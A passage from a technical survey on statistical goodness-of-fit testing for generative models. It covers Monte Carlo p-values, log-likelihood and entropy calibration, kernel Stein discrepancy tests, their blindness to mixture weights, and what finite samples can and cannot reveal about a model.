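The Rosenblatt transform requires conditional probabilities, which are unavailable for many models. For this reason, *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) implements it only for two variables. Language models compute these probabilities directly. The tester puts the vocabulary in a fixed order, adds up the model's probabilities for all tokens before the actual one in that order, and adds a random fraction of the actual token's probability. With a normalizing flow,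 the tester can instead run the model backwards to turn data into noise, whose coordinates are independent standard normals if the model is right.

The order of the coordinates can change the result. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, gives the example of two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 and a single observation, (2, 0). Transforming the first coordinate first gives 0.977 and 0.000018, while starting with the second gives 0.5 and 0.999998. The observation is equally surprising either way, but a test that rejects only for small values detects it only in the first order. Pournaderi therefore transforms the observation in many random orders and pools the evidence. When only a few coordinates were wrong, this raised power by three to six percentage points over a single random order.

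Covington and Miller prove that if P gives no probability to events the model rules out, the transformed data keep all the information in the original data, whatever the order. The order therefore affects the power of a particular test, but any difference detectable in the original data can still be detected by some test on the transformed data. The tester must choose the order before seeing the data. With one variable, the choice is between G(x) and 1 − G(x), and always picking the smaller one raises the rate of false rejections from 5% to 10%.

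### Simulating the null distribution

Pearson's and Birnbaum's tables each serve one statistic. A Monte Carlo test works with any statistic T for which large values count against the model:

1. Compute T on the m real data points.
2. Draw B datasets of m points each from the model.
3. Compute T on each of them.
4. Count the number b of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one.

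The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Cappelli and colleagues used the same formula with null scores from the reference distribution, but here the null scores come from the model. Balakrishnan and Wasserman also use this method to find the threshold for the truncated chi-squared statistic, which has no standard table.

If P = Q, the real dataset and the B simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so the real one is equally likely to have any rank among them. With B = 99, the p-value is at most 0.05 when the real value is among the five largest of 100, which happens exactly 5% of the time. If the statistic can produce ties, counting them as in step 4 makes the test slightly conservative, and *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) breaks them at random instead. The simulated values estimate the true 95th percentile only roughly, but the argument uses only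 the ranks, so the test is still exact, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out. A small B reduces power somewhat and makes the p-value vary more from run to run, but it doesn't raise the false rejection rate.

Many people report b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). This estimates the tail probability without bias, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using it as a p-value usually rejects correct models too often. With 20 simulated datasets and a 5% level, the rejection rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. b/B can also be exactly zero, which no finite number of simulations can justify.

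Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov thresholds, the ranking argument needs a model that was fixed in advance, and it also needs independent draws. Energy-based models usually produce samples by a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo), and if the walk starts at the real data and is too short, the samples still depend on the starting point. *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with one standard normal observation and a walk whose successive values have a correlation of −0.8. Samples taken one step from the observation tend to lie on the opposite side of zero, so a moderately large observation looks extreme. With many such samples, a test at the 5% level rejects a correct model about 29% of the time. After two steps, the samples tend to lie on the same side as the observation, and the test almost never rejects.

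Barber and Ramdas prove that an even number of steps at most doubles the false rejection rate if the walk is reversible (it looks the same run forwards or backwards). An older method by Besag and Clifford keeps the level exact by running the walk backwards from the data to a random intermediate point, then starting every copy from there. If the walk is slow, however, the p-value depends heavily on where that point is.

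A Monte Carlo test doesn't always use the model's probabilities. If T is the average length of stay, a file of generated records is enough to run the test, so it is a two-sample test by the definition used here. The test is model-based when T itself depends on q, as Pearson's statistic does.

### Log-likelihood and its blind spot

The most obvious statistic of this kind is the average log-likelihood of the real data, (1/m) Σ log q(xᵢ). Both very low and very high values are evidence against the model. For example, a dataset containing only zeros has the highest possible log-likelihood under a standard normal model, but the model would never produce it. A sensible T is therefore the absolute difference between the average log-likelihood and its expected value under the model.

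For a standard normal model,

log q(x) = −½ log 2π − ½x².

Under the model, x² averages 1, so the expected log-likelihood is −1.419. If every real data point is either +1 or −1, then x² is always 1, every point has a log-likelihood of exactly −1.419, and T is zero. The test never rejects, however much data the tester collects, so it has less power than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only 20 such points to reject the model, because the gap between the cumulative distribution curves is at least 0.34 and the threshold is about 0.30.

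Less artificial data cause the same problem. Under this model, the log-likelihood depends on the data only through the average of x². If the real data are normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, that average is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as it is under the model. The model has the wrong mean and standard deviation, but in large samples the test rejects it only about 4% of the time.

This blind spot is large in high dimensions. A standard normal model in D dimensions gives the same density to all points at the same distance from the origin. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has D = 3,072 values, and nearly all draws from the model lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin, in a thin shell around √D = 55.4. Almost no draws land near the origin, even though the density is highest there. The shell is the model's typical set, which *SCOPED* (2025) defines for any model as the points whose negative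 log density is within a chosen margin of the model's entropy. A log-likelihood test checks only whether the data lie in this set. A point with all 3,072 coordinates equal to +1 and a point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else both lie in it. *StressDream* (2026) notes that a typical draw must also have many other statistics close to their expected values.

Trained image models fail in a related way. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) recounts that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the difference between high density and typicality, errors in the trained models, or the large influence of low-level features on the likelihood.

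Bomatter and colleagues use a flow to turn each image back into noise and test whether its 3,072 values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They use the Anderson–Darling statistic to check the shape of the values' distribution, and correlations between positions to check independence. A vector of ones would fail the first check. They set the threshold using other real images because trained flows are imperfect. The procedure therefore tests whether an image is unlike those images, not whether P = Q.

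For language models, researchers call the same comparison entropy calibration, because the expected log-likelihood of a model's own text is the negative of the model's entropy. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of GPT-2's output rises as the text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on open models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia passages, stories and code. Entropy per token rose with position in the generated texts, while the models' average loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Human text was more probable under these models than their own output, so a test that rejected only low likelihoods would not have detected the mismatch.

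Larger models were hardly better on prose. By the fitted trend, a model 100 times larger would still have about 80% of the gap on prose, compared with 25% on code. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy but increased the loss on human text. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. A model tuned just enough to close the gap would pass the log-likelihood test while fitting human text less well than it did before tuning.

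### The unknown entropy

Developers often report the average log-likelihood on held-out data as a measure of quality. To see what it measures, let p be the density of the real data and write log q(x) as log p(x) − log(p(x)/q(x)). Averaging over the real data gives

E_P[log q(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the average of −log p(x). It measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)). It measures the model's error and is zero if P = Q and positive otherwise.

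A standard normal model Q can have the same average log-likelihood, −1.419, on data from two different distributions. The data distribution P may match the model exactly, with an entropy of 1.419 and a divergence of zero, or it may be a normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, with an entropy of 1.196 and a divergence of 0.223. The log-likelihood test compares the average log-likelihood with −H(Q), so it cannot detect a difference between P and Q when the divergence equals H(Q) − H(P), as in the second case.

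Estimating the entropy of the data from samples works only in low dimension. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2025) cites a best possible error that shrinks like m^(−2/d) for estimating the divergence between two unknown densities in d dimensions, where m is the sample size. At d = 100, ten times as much data reduces that error by less than 5%.

Comparing two models on the same data removes the unknown term:

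E_P[log q₁(x) − log q₂(x)] = KL(P‖Q₂) − KL(P‖Q₁).

*How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) already used this cancellation to compare forecasts. The tester averages the difference in log-likelihood over the real data points and gets a confidence interval from the standard error. Gao, Sun and Su prove that, within the large family of f-divergences, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its multiples allow this cancellation.

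They compared two versions of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, one with 50 denoising steps and one with 100. The versions had similar Fréchet Inception Distances, 4.67 and 4.16. The average log-likelihood was 17.0 lower with 50 steps (90% confidence interval 16.6 to 17.4), so the version with 100 steps was clearly closer to the data. An interval based on an MMD between image features included zero. When they compared GPT-2 with a copy stored at lower numerical precision, the interval ran from −0.002 to 0.008, so they found no significant difference. These intervals only compare models with each other, so the better model may still be far from P.

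The comparison also requires normalised densities. For two energy-based models, the difference in log-likelihood contains the unknown term log Z₂ − log Z₁. A Monte Carlo test based on log-likelihood avoids this problem because log Z shifts the real and simulated values equally. However, it needs fresh samples, which are slow to produce for these models. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, count both requirements among the main drawbacks of existing goodness-of-fit tests.

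## Stein tests: using the slope of the model's log density

Stein tests use only the model's score s(x), the slope of log q(x), so they need neither a normalised density nor generated samples. The statistician Charles Stein introduced the identity behind them to measure how far a sum of random variables is from a normal distribution. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) dates the identity's practical use for checking samples mainly to 2015.

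### Stein's identity

Take a model of one variable with density q, and any smooth function f. The score is s(x) = q′(x)/q(x), so the average of f′(x) + f(x)s(x) under the model is

∫ [f′(x) + f(x)s(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ [f′(x)q(x) + f(x)q′(x)] dx = ∫ (fq)′(x) dx.

This is integration by parts. The last integral equals the value of f(x)q(x) at the far right minus its value at the far left. Both values are zero unless f grows faster than q shrinks, so the average is zero too.

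For a standard normal model, s(x) = −x. With f(x) = x, the expression becomes 1 − x², which averages zero under the model because x² averages 1. If the real data have mean zero and variance 1.44, the average is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so the data can't have come from this model.

A Stein test needs a rich set of functions f to have power against all alternatives. If every real data point is +1 or −1, then f(x) = x gives 1 − x² = 0 at every point, so a test using only this function misses the mismatch, as the log-likelihood test does. But f(x) = x³ gives 3x² − x⁴, which averages zero under the model (where x⁴ averages 3) and equals 2 at every one of these points.

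The identity also holds for the real data with their own score, which we can write s_P. Subtracting one version from the other gives

average of f′(x) + f(x)s(x) over real data = average of f(x)(s(x) − s_P(x)) over real data.

The tester can compute the left side without knowing s_P. The right side shows that the test responds to differences between the two scores where there are real data.

The identity can fail for data with a hard boundary. Suppose the hospital models length of stay in weeks with the density exp(−x) for x ≥ 0, whose score is −1 everywhere. With f(x) = 1, the average is −1 instead of 0 even if the model is right, because q isn't zero at x = 0. Restricting the test to functions with f(0) = 0 fixes this. *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Xu, 2022) treats many Stein tests as choices of an auxiliary function that multiplies f, and finds that the choice affects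 power as well as validity.

### The kernel Stein discrepancy

Doubling f doubles the average, so a search for the worst f needs a limit on the size of f. A kernel k gives a way to measure that size. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps at points zᵢ, f(x) = Σ cᵢk(x, zᵢ), its squared size is Σ cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). The functions of size at most 1, together with their limits, form the kernel's unit ball. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the largest average that any function in this ball reaches on the real data.

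Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, showed that no search is necessary, as did Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton independently in the same year. The squared KSD is the average, over independent pairs of real data points, of the Stein kernel

u(x, x′) = s(x)s(x′)k(x, x′) + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

The four terms come from applying the operation f′ + fs to the kernel twice, once in each argument. For data with several coordinates, the products become dot products and the last term becomes a sum over coordinates. The usual estimate is the mean of u(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different data points. It is unbiased and, like the MMD estimate, can be negative.

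For a standard normal model and the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the formula simplifies to

u(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) · [xx′ + 1 − 2(x − x′)²].

Two data points that are both at +1 or both at −1 have u = 2. A point at +1 and one at −1 have u = −8exp(−2), or −1.08. With ten points at each value, the estimate, which is the mean of u over all pairs, is 0.38. If the model were right, the estimate from 20 points would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so 0.38 is almost five standard deviations too high.

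We don't need the normalising constant because u depends on the model only through the score. We also don't need generated samples. If we compute MMD with u as the kernel, the two averages that would normally be estimated from generated points are exactly zero, because for any fixed x, u(x, y) averages to zero when y comes from the model. Only the average over pairs of real points remains.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true KSD is zero only if P = Q, provided P has a smooth density and the mean squared difference between the scores is finite. Liu, Lee and Jordan give an exception where the data follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and the model is normal.

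### Setting the threshold

The distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis depends on the model and the kernel, so there is no table of thresholds. The standard solution is the wild bootstrap:

1. Compute u(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of real data points.
2. Draw m points from the data with replacement, and let wᵢ be the number of times that point i comes up.
3. Average (wᵢ − 1)(wⱼ − 1)u(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different points.
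4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject the model if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the resulting values.

The factors wᵢ − 1 average to zero, so the reweighted values scatter around zero even if the model is wrong, and they imitate the noise in the estimate under a correct model. The reweighting reuses the Stein kernel values already computed and needs no samples from the model. But the test's level is correct only in the limit of many data points, and *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models* (Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton, 2023) warns against the method for small samples. If the model is easy to sample, a Monte Carlo test with the KSD as its statistic is exact at any sample size.

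The theory above assumes independent data. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (Gao and Arias-Castro, 2026) describes an R package that also covers data in which successive observations depend on each other.

### Faster and more powerful versions

With 100,000 data points, the full test needs about five billion pairs. A simple shortcut is to average u over the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and so on, which takes time proportional to m but costs a lot of power. Jitkrittum, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test*, found a better one. They start from the Stein witness function

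g(v) = average over real data of s(x)k(x, v) + ∂k(x, v)/∂x,

which is zero for every location v if P = Q. The KSD measures the overall size of g. Their finite-set Stein discrepancy (FSSD) evaluates g at just a few locations and averages the squares.

For the data at ±1 and the Gaussian kernel, g(0) is zero by symmetry, while g(1) is −0.30. A test that used only the location zero would therefore miss the misfit. Such locations are rare because g is analytic with a Gaussian kernel, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero at a randomly chosen location with probability one. One random location is therefore enough in theory, but the value there may be tiny, so Jitkrittum and colleagues set aside part of the data to choose locations and a kernel width that maximise the approximate power. In their experiments, the power was comparable to that of the full test. The chosen locations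 also show where the model fits badly.

*Random Feature Stein Discrepancies* (2018) presents another family of linear-time tests. With ten random features, the best of them had a power of at least 93% in almost every experiment and beat the other linear-time tests, including FSSD.

Kernel width matters as much for KSD as for MMD. KSDAgg combines KSD tests that use many different kernels, as MMDAgg does for MMD tests.

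Even with a well-chosen width, the KSD gives little weight to fine detail. Hagrass and colleagues write the squared KSD as

KSD² = Σ λᵢaᵢ²,

where the aᵢ describe how p/q differs from 1, from broad patterns to increasingly fine ones, and the weights λᵢ shrink towards zero. A difference confined to fine patterns may therefore be large and still contribute almost nothing. Their regularised test divides each weight by approximately itself, for instance by λᵢ + λ with a small constant λ, so that fine and broad patterns count about equally until the weights become smaller than λ.

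Hagrass and colleagues measure the gain by the smallest chi-squared divergence (the average of (p/q − 1)² under the model) that a test can reliably detect. If λᵢ shrinks like i^(−β) and θ measures the smoothness of the difference, the best possible rate is m^(−4θβ/(4θβ+1)), but the ordinary KSD test cannot do better than m^(−2θ/(2θ+1)). For β = 2 and θ = 1/2, these are m^(−4/5) and m^(−1/2), so ten times as much data divides the smallest detectable divergence by 6.3 at the best rate and by 3.2 for the ordinary test. The regularised test achieves the best rate for a wide range of θ. Since the right λ depends on the unknown θ and β, they also combine tests with several values of λ, which gives almost the same rate.

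### Models fitted to the same data

All these tests assume the model was fixed in advance. Suppose instead the hospital fits a normal distribution to its data by maximum likelihood and then tests the fit on the same data. The fitted mean and variance match those of the data, so the Stein averages for f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x − mean are zero by construction. The wild bootstrap doesn't account for this, so it gives the wrong threshold.

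Huang and Niu (2025), in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, solve this problem for a composite null hypothesis, the claim that the data come from some member of a family of models. They estimate how much each data point influences the fitted parameters and use this to correct its contribution to the Stein average. They then apply random weights to the corrected contributions, which requires only one model fit and no generated samples. Brück, Reimoser and Baier (2025), in *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy and a bootstrap*, also account for the fitting, but refit the model for every bootstrap sample. In Huang and Niu's simulations, their test often had equal or greater power and needed far less computing time.

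Huang and Niu's theory covers models with a fixed number of parameters, whose estimates behave like averages over the data when m is large. It does not cover neural networks with millions of weights, so testing on held-out data remains the simpler option for most generative models.

### Discrete data, sequences and hidden variables

Text and other discrete data have no gradient, but a ratio of probabilities can take its place. Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, describe a version for data whose coordinates each take one of L values. They arrange the values in a circle. The score for one coordinate is then

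q(x with that coordinate moved to the next value) / q(x) − 1,

and a difference between neighbouring values replaces f′. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio.

Sequences of varying length need a different construction, because inserting a word changes the number of coordinates. Baum and colleagues compare each text x with its neighbours, the texts that result from inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol. In place of f′ + fs they use

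Σ h(q(y)/q(x)) · (f(y) − f(x)), with h(t) = t/(1 + t),

where the sum runs over the neighbours y of x. To see why this averages zero under the model, multiply h(q(y)/q(x)) by the probability q(x). The result, q(x)q(y)/(q(x) + q(y)), is the same when x and y change places, so the term for going from x to y cancels the term for going back.

One experiment used GPT-2. The model was the distribution of GPT-2's continuations of "How are", restricted to those that ended in a question mark within five tokens. GPT-2 gives every text an exact probability, but the restriction makes the normalising constant unknown. The test data mixed these continuations with continuations of "Where is". With 50 texts, the KSD test detected the mixture more often than an MMD test on generated texts.

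In another experiment, the same KSD test missed a much cruder error. The model's sequences had an average length of 8 symbols, and the test failed to reject the model even when the average length in the data was as high as 20, with everything else unchanged. This is probably because the test compares only texts whose lengths differ by at most one symbol. If a sequence stops with a fixed probability after each symbol, an average length of 8 means that it continues with probability 7/8, and an average of 20 means 19/20. These probabilities are close, even though the average lengths are very different. Baum and colleagues recommend testing the lengths separately with a classical test.

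For many models with hidden variables z, such as variational autoencoders, even an unnormalised q(x) is out of reach. Kanagawa and colleagues use the identity

s(x) = average of s(x | z) over the values of z that the model considers plausible given x.

For example, if a variational autoencoder adds normal noise with variance σ² to its decoder's output, then s(x | z) = (decoder output − x)/σ². The tester can sample z given x by Markov chain Monte Carlo and average s(x | z) over the samples. Kanagawa and colleagues use these averages to test which of two models has the smaller KSD, with a threshold that accounts for the extra noise from sampling z.

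Hagrass and colleagues list further versions for directions on a sphere, graphs, censored survival times and whole functions.

### Why the score hides the weights of separate modes

The identity for hidden variables also explains the best-known weakness of Stein tests. Suppose a model is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and 4. The hidden variable is the component a point came from. The score at x is the average of the two components' scores, −(x + 4) and −(x − 4), weighted by the probability that x came from each.

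At x = −3, the odds that the point came from the right-hand component are exp(−24), or about 4 in 100 billion. With weights of 80/20 instead of 50/50, the odds would be a quarter of that. Either way, the score is −1 to nine decimal places. The weights noticeably affect the score only near the midpoint, where it is 0 for equal weights and −2.4 for 80/20, and only about one point in 740 falls within one unit of the midpoint.

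Suppose the real data split 80/20 but otherwise match the model exactly. The mean squared difference between the two scores is then about 0.0003. If the weights were right but the whole model were shifted by 0.02, the difference would be larger, at 0.0004. When the kernel never exceeds 1, the squared KSD can't exceed the mean squared score difference, so changing the kernel's width doesn't help. But counting the points on each side reveals the error. Of 50 real points, about 40 fall on the left, where the model predicts 25 with a standard deviation of 3.5, a difference of about four standard deviations.

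Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, proved that the mean squared score difference approaches zero as two such modes move apart, whatever their weights. They also computed the worst f for Gaussian and slower-decaying kernels of five widths and found it was almost zero everywhere. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) found the same problem in discrete data, with a mixture of two well-separated Poisson distributions.

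Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured the effect on power. The model was again an equal mixture of two normal distributions, but all 1,000 data points came from the left-hand one. When the centres were at least six standard deviations apart, the KSD test rejected about 5% of the time, no more often than it rejects a correct model. The KSDAgg and FSSD tests did no better. Liu, Duncan and Gandy also proved that the KSD test gains no power in the limit if the sample size grows more slowly than exp(Δ²/64), where Δ is the distance between the centres.

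A Stein test may miss a mode that only the model has, but it easily detects the reverse error, a mode in the data that the model lacks. If the data have a mode at 4 and the model has only the one at −4, the model's score at x = 4 is −8, while the score of the data distribution there is about zero.

Score matching, a common way to train energy-based models, minimises the same mean squared score difference. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) notes that any reweighting of well-separated components satisfies this objective equally well. A model trained this way may have badly wrong component weights, and the KSD test is unlikely to detect the error. The paper's workaround is to cluster the data, fit a model to each cluster and weight each model by the number of points in its cluster.

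### Remedies

Counting requires the model's probability for each mode. For an energy-based model, finding these probabilities means integrating exp(−E(x)) over each mode separately or generating samples, which the KSD was meant to avoid. The proposed remedies therefore try to make wrong mode weights change the score where the data are.

Wenliang and Kanagawa add noise to the data, which spreads points into the gap between the modes. They also raise the model's density to a power β below 1, which flattens the model and multiplies its score by β. For each noise level they choose the β that gives the smallest KSD, then take the largest of these values over all noise levels. The result is more sensitive to the mixture weights than the KSD is, but it still didn't identify the correct weights reliably. It can also be positive when P = Q, because noise and flattening change most distributions in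 different ways. It can't distinguish two normal distributions that differ only in variance, so they suggest using it after an ordinary KSD test.

Liu, Duncan and Gandy move the data points instead. For each point x, they propose a jump from one mode to the corresponding point x′ in another. When the modes have the same shape, they accept the jump with probability min(1, q(x′)/q(x)). These jumps leave the model's distribution unchanged, so data drawn from the model still follow that distribution afterwards, and the test keeps its level.

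If the weights are wrong, too many points jump out of the overpopulated mode. The KSD can detect this only if the jumps are slightly too long or too short, so that the arriving points change the shape of the mode where they land. Jumps of exactly the distance between the modes change only how many points each mode has, which the KSD can't detect. Liu, Duncan and Gandy try 51 jump lengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the distance between the modes, and either add up the resulting statistics or choose the best length on held-out data.

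In one dimension, with 1,000 points, this raised the power from about 5% to nearly 100% unless the weights were almost right. A harder example used samples of possible sensor locations that had clearly missed some modes. The version with a tuned jump length rejected these samples in eight of ten runs, while the version that adds up the statistics never did, and neither did the ordinary KSD test, KSDAgg or FSSD. Both versions must first find the modes and estimate their shapes, which is difficult and takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

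Diffusion models suggest another approach, because they learn the score of noisy data at many noise levels. In the example with modes at −4 and 4, adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes the modes overlap, and the mean squared score difference between the 50/50 and 80/20 mixtures rises from 0.0003 to about 0.007. This helps explain the result in the title of *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026). *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) reviews work linking the recovery of the weights to the score's accuracy at the intermediate noise levels where modes overlap. A tester could add noise to the real data and run a KSD test with the score for that noise level.

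The noise level has to be right, though. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that averaging a score-matching loss over all noise levels may not fix the problem, because the average still includes levels at which the modes stay separate. It also shows that matching second derivatives of the log density doesn't help.

### Fast-decaying kernels and thin surfaces

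A Gaussian kernel falls to almost zero within a few widths, so u(x, x′) is close to zero for every pair of points if they are all far apart, even if they lie where the model's density is negligible. Researchers have constructed sequences of point sets that don't converge to any distribution but whose KSD approaches zero. The inverse multiquadric kernel, (1 + ‖x − x′‖²/λ)^(−1/2), decays much more slowly and avoids this problem for many models, including mixtures of normal distributions with a common covariance. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that such sequences can't arise in a test, where all points come independently from one fixed distribution P. The slower kernel therefore matters more for comparing samplers with the KSD than for testing a model.

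Thin surfaces are a more serious problem for tests. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often picture them as lying near a curved surface of much lower dimension. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian model with standard deviation 1 along a line and 0.01 across it has a score of −x along the line and −10,000y across it. At a typical point, the sizes of these are around 1 and 100. The terms across the line dominate the Stein kernel, so a small error in the model's thickness can outweigh a large error in how it distributes points along the line. *When Scores Learn Geometry* proves more generally that, as the thickness σ shrinks, the score's information about the surface is stronger than its information about the distribution along it by a factor of order 1/σ². Rescaling the coordinates solves the problem in the two-dimensional example, but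 no single rescaling works everywhere on a curved surface.

### Learned scores

When a neural network supplies the score, Stein's identity holds only as well as the network approximates the true score. Suppose the true score of a standard normal model is −x and the network returns −x + 0.05. With f(x) = 1, the average in Stein's identity is then 0.05 under the model instead of zero. The standard error from m data points is 1/√m, so with 100 points the error is half a standard error, too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 points it is five standard errors, and the test rejects a correct model.

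*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) proposes a correction for a related problem, detecting whether new data differ from a classifier's training data. It uses the classifier as f and learns the score from the training data. It then subtracts the average over held-out training data from the same average over the new data. If the data distribution has not changed, the difference is zero on average, however poor the score is. If it has changed, errors in the score can still weaken or exaggerate the signal. Applying this correction to a generative model would require samples from the model in place of the held-out data, so the test would again depend on generated data. Estimating a missing score from generated samples has the same drawback.

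Diffusion models add a complication because their score at noise level t is the score of the noisy data. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noisy data then have variance 1.25 and score −0.8x. Applying this score to clean data with f(x) = x gives an average of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 rather than 0, even though the model is exactly right. Kozyra and Reinert evaluate the score on noisy images but the classifier's derivatives on clean ones, and acknowledge that this generally breaks the identity. They treat the discrepancy as additional error in the score.

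Adding the same noise to the data before testing restores the identity, since 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0. As in the denoiser test, the noise does not completely hide any difference, but it makes differences in fine detail harder to detect. The test still checks only the network's score. Users receive images from a sampler that takes a limited number of denoising steps, and the distribution of those images can differ from the one the score describes.

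## What samples hide about a model and what they show

A Stein test uses no generated samples, so it can miss errors in the sampler. A two-sample test is limited because the tester has to estimate everything about the model from n samples.

### What a finite sample leaves unknown

With unlimited samples, the tester could recover Q exactly, because the share of generated points in each region approaches the region's probability under Q, and these probabilities together determine Q. In practice the tester has only n samples, so the probabilities of unlikely regions remain uncertain.

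If a region has probability q under the model, the chance that none of n generated samples falls in it is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hospital that generates 1,000 patient records and finds no case of a rare disease can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the model gives the disease a probability below about 0.3%. With access to the model's probabilities, the hospital could look up the value.

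Knowing the model's probability for a disease makes a large difference when the disease occurs in the real data. Say the hospital decides in advance to check for the disease and finds one case in 100 real records, and the model's probability for it is one in a billion. If the hospital knows that probability, the p-value is one in ten million. A two-sample test can only compare the one case among 100 real records with none among n generated ones. Under the null hypothesis, the case is equally likely to be any of the pooled records, so the p-value is 100/(100 + n), or 0.09 with 1,000 generated records. The test needs 1,900 generated records to reject at the 5% level, and about a billion to match the p-value from the known probability.

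Averages are much easier to estimate. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the average over n generated samples has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), whatever the dimension of the data. With 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.005. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD use only averages over the model, so estimating them from samples adds little error when there are many generated samples.

Estimating the density at a particular data point is harder. For a standard normal model in ten dimensions, one could estimate the density at the origin by counting the generated samples that land in a small box around it. If the box has sides of length 0.1, only about one sample in 100 trillion lands in it. With sides of length 1, about one in 15,000 does, but the density at the centre of the box is 3.5 times the density at its corners, so the count gives only an average density over the box. The score is even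 harder to estimate, because it depends on how the density changes from point to point.

Samples can also hide how variables depend on each other. In a record with 20 yes/no fields, the first 19 fields have 524,288 possible combinations, and the probability of a "yes" in the last field may be different for each. Most of these combinations never appear in a sample of 10,000 generated records. A language model computes such conditional probabilities directly, even for a text too improbable to ever appear in a sample.

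Computation is the other obstacle. A generator is a program that turns a random seed into an output, so its owner could in principle run it on every seed and count how often each output appears. With a 64-bit seed, this would take about 585,000 years at a million runs per second.

Cryptography provides an extreme case. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into 1,000 bits. Its possible outputs are a tiny fraction of all 1,000-bit strings, so the total variation distance between its outputs and truly random strings is almost 1. Yet by the definition of security, no feasible test on samples can tell the two apart. If a test could use the generator's probabilities, one truly random string would be enough to reveal the difference, because that string would almost certainly have probability zero under the generator.

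### When both distributions answer probability queries

In *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014) work out how much it helps a tester to have probabilities for both distributions. The tester can draw samples from each distribution and look up the exact probability of any of k categories under either one.

A tester who can look up the probability of any category under both P and Q can test whether the distributions are equal by drawing categories from both and rejecting if the two probabilities differ for any of them. If the total variation distance is ε, the categories that are more probable under P than under Q have a total probability of at least ε under P. Each draw from P therefore exposes a difference with probability at least ε, so 3/ε draws are enough to find one with 95% probability. For ε = 0.01, that is 300 draws, regardless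 of the number of categories. If the tester has only samples from P, the number needed grows like √k/ε² for k categories, even if the tester knows Q completely.

Canonne and Rubinfeld also prove that no method can improve on 1/ε draws and queries by more than a constant factor. They start from a uniform distribution, pick a block of neighbouring categories with total probability ε at a random position, and move all its probability onto one category. Each draw or query has about an ε chance of landing in the block, and one that lands outside it gives no information about the change.

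To estimate the distance itself, the tester can use

total variation distance = average over P of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)).

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the number of draws needed for the average to estimate the distance to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². About 740 draws are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. This method also works if the answers are off by a small percentage, whereas any rounding difference would make the simple equality test reject.

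Access to cumulative probabilities also helps with other questions. Canonne (2018), in *Big Data on the Rise?*, studies how to test whether probabilities never increase from one category to the next. With samples alone, the number needed again grows at least like √k/ε². A test that can also query cumulative probabilities needs about 1/ε⁴ samples and queries in total, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of categories.

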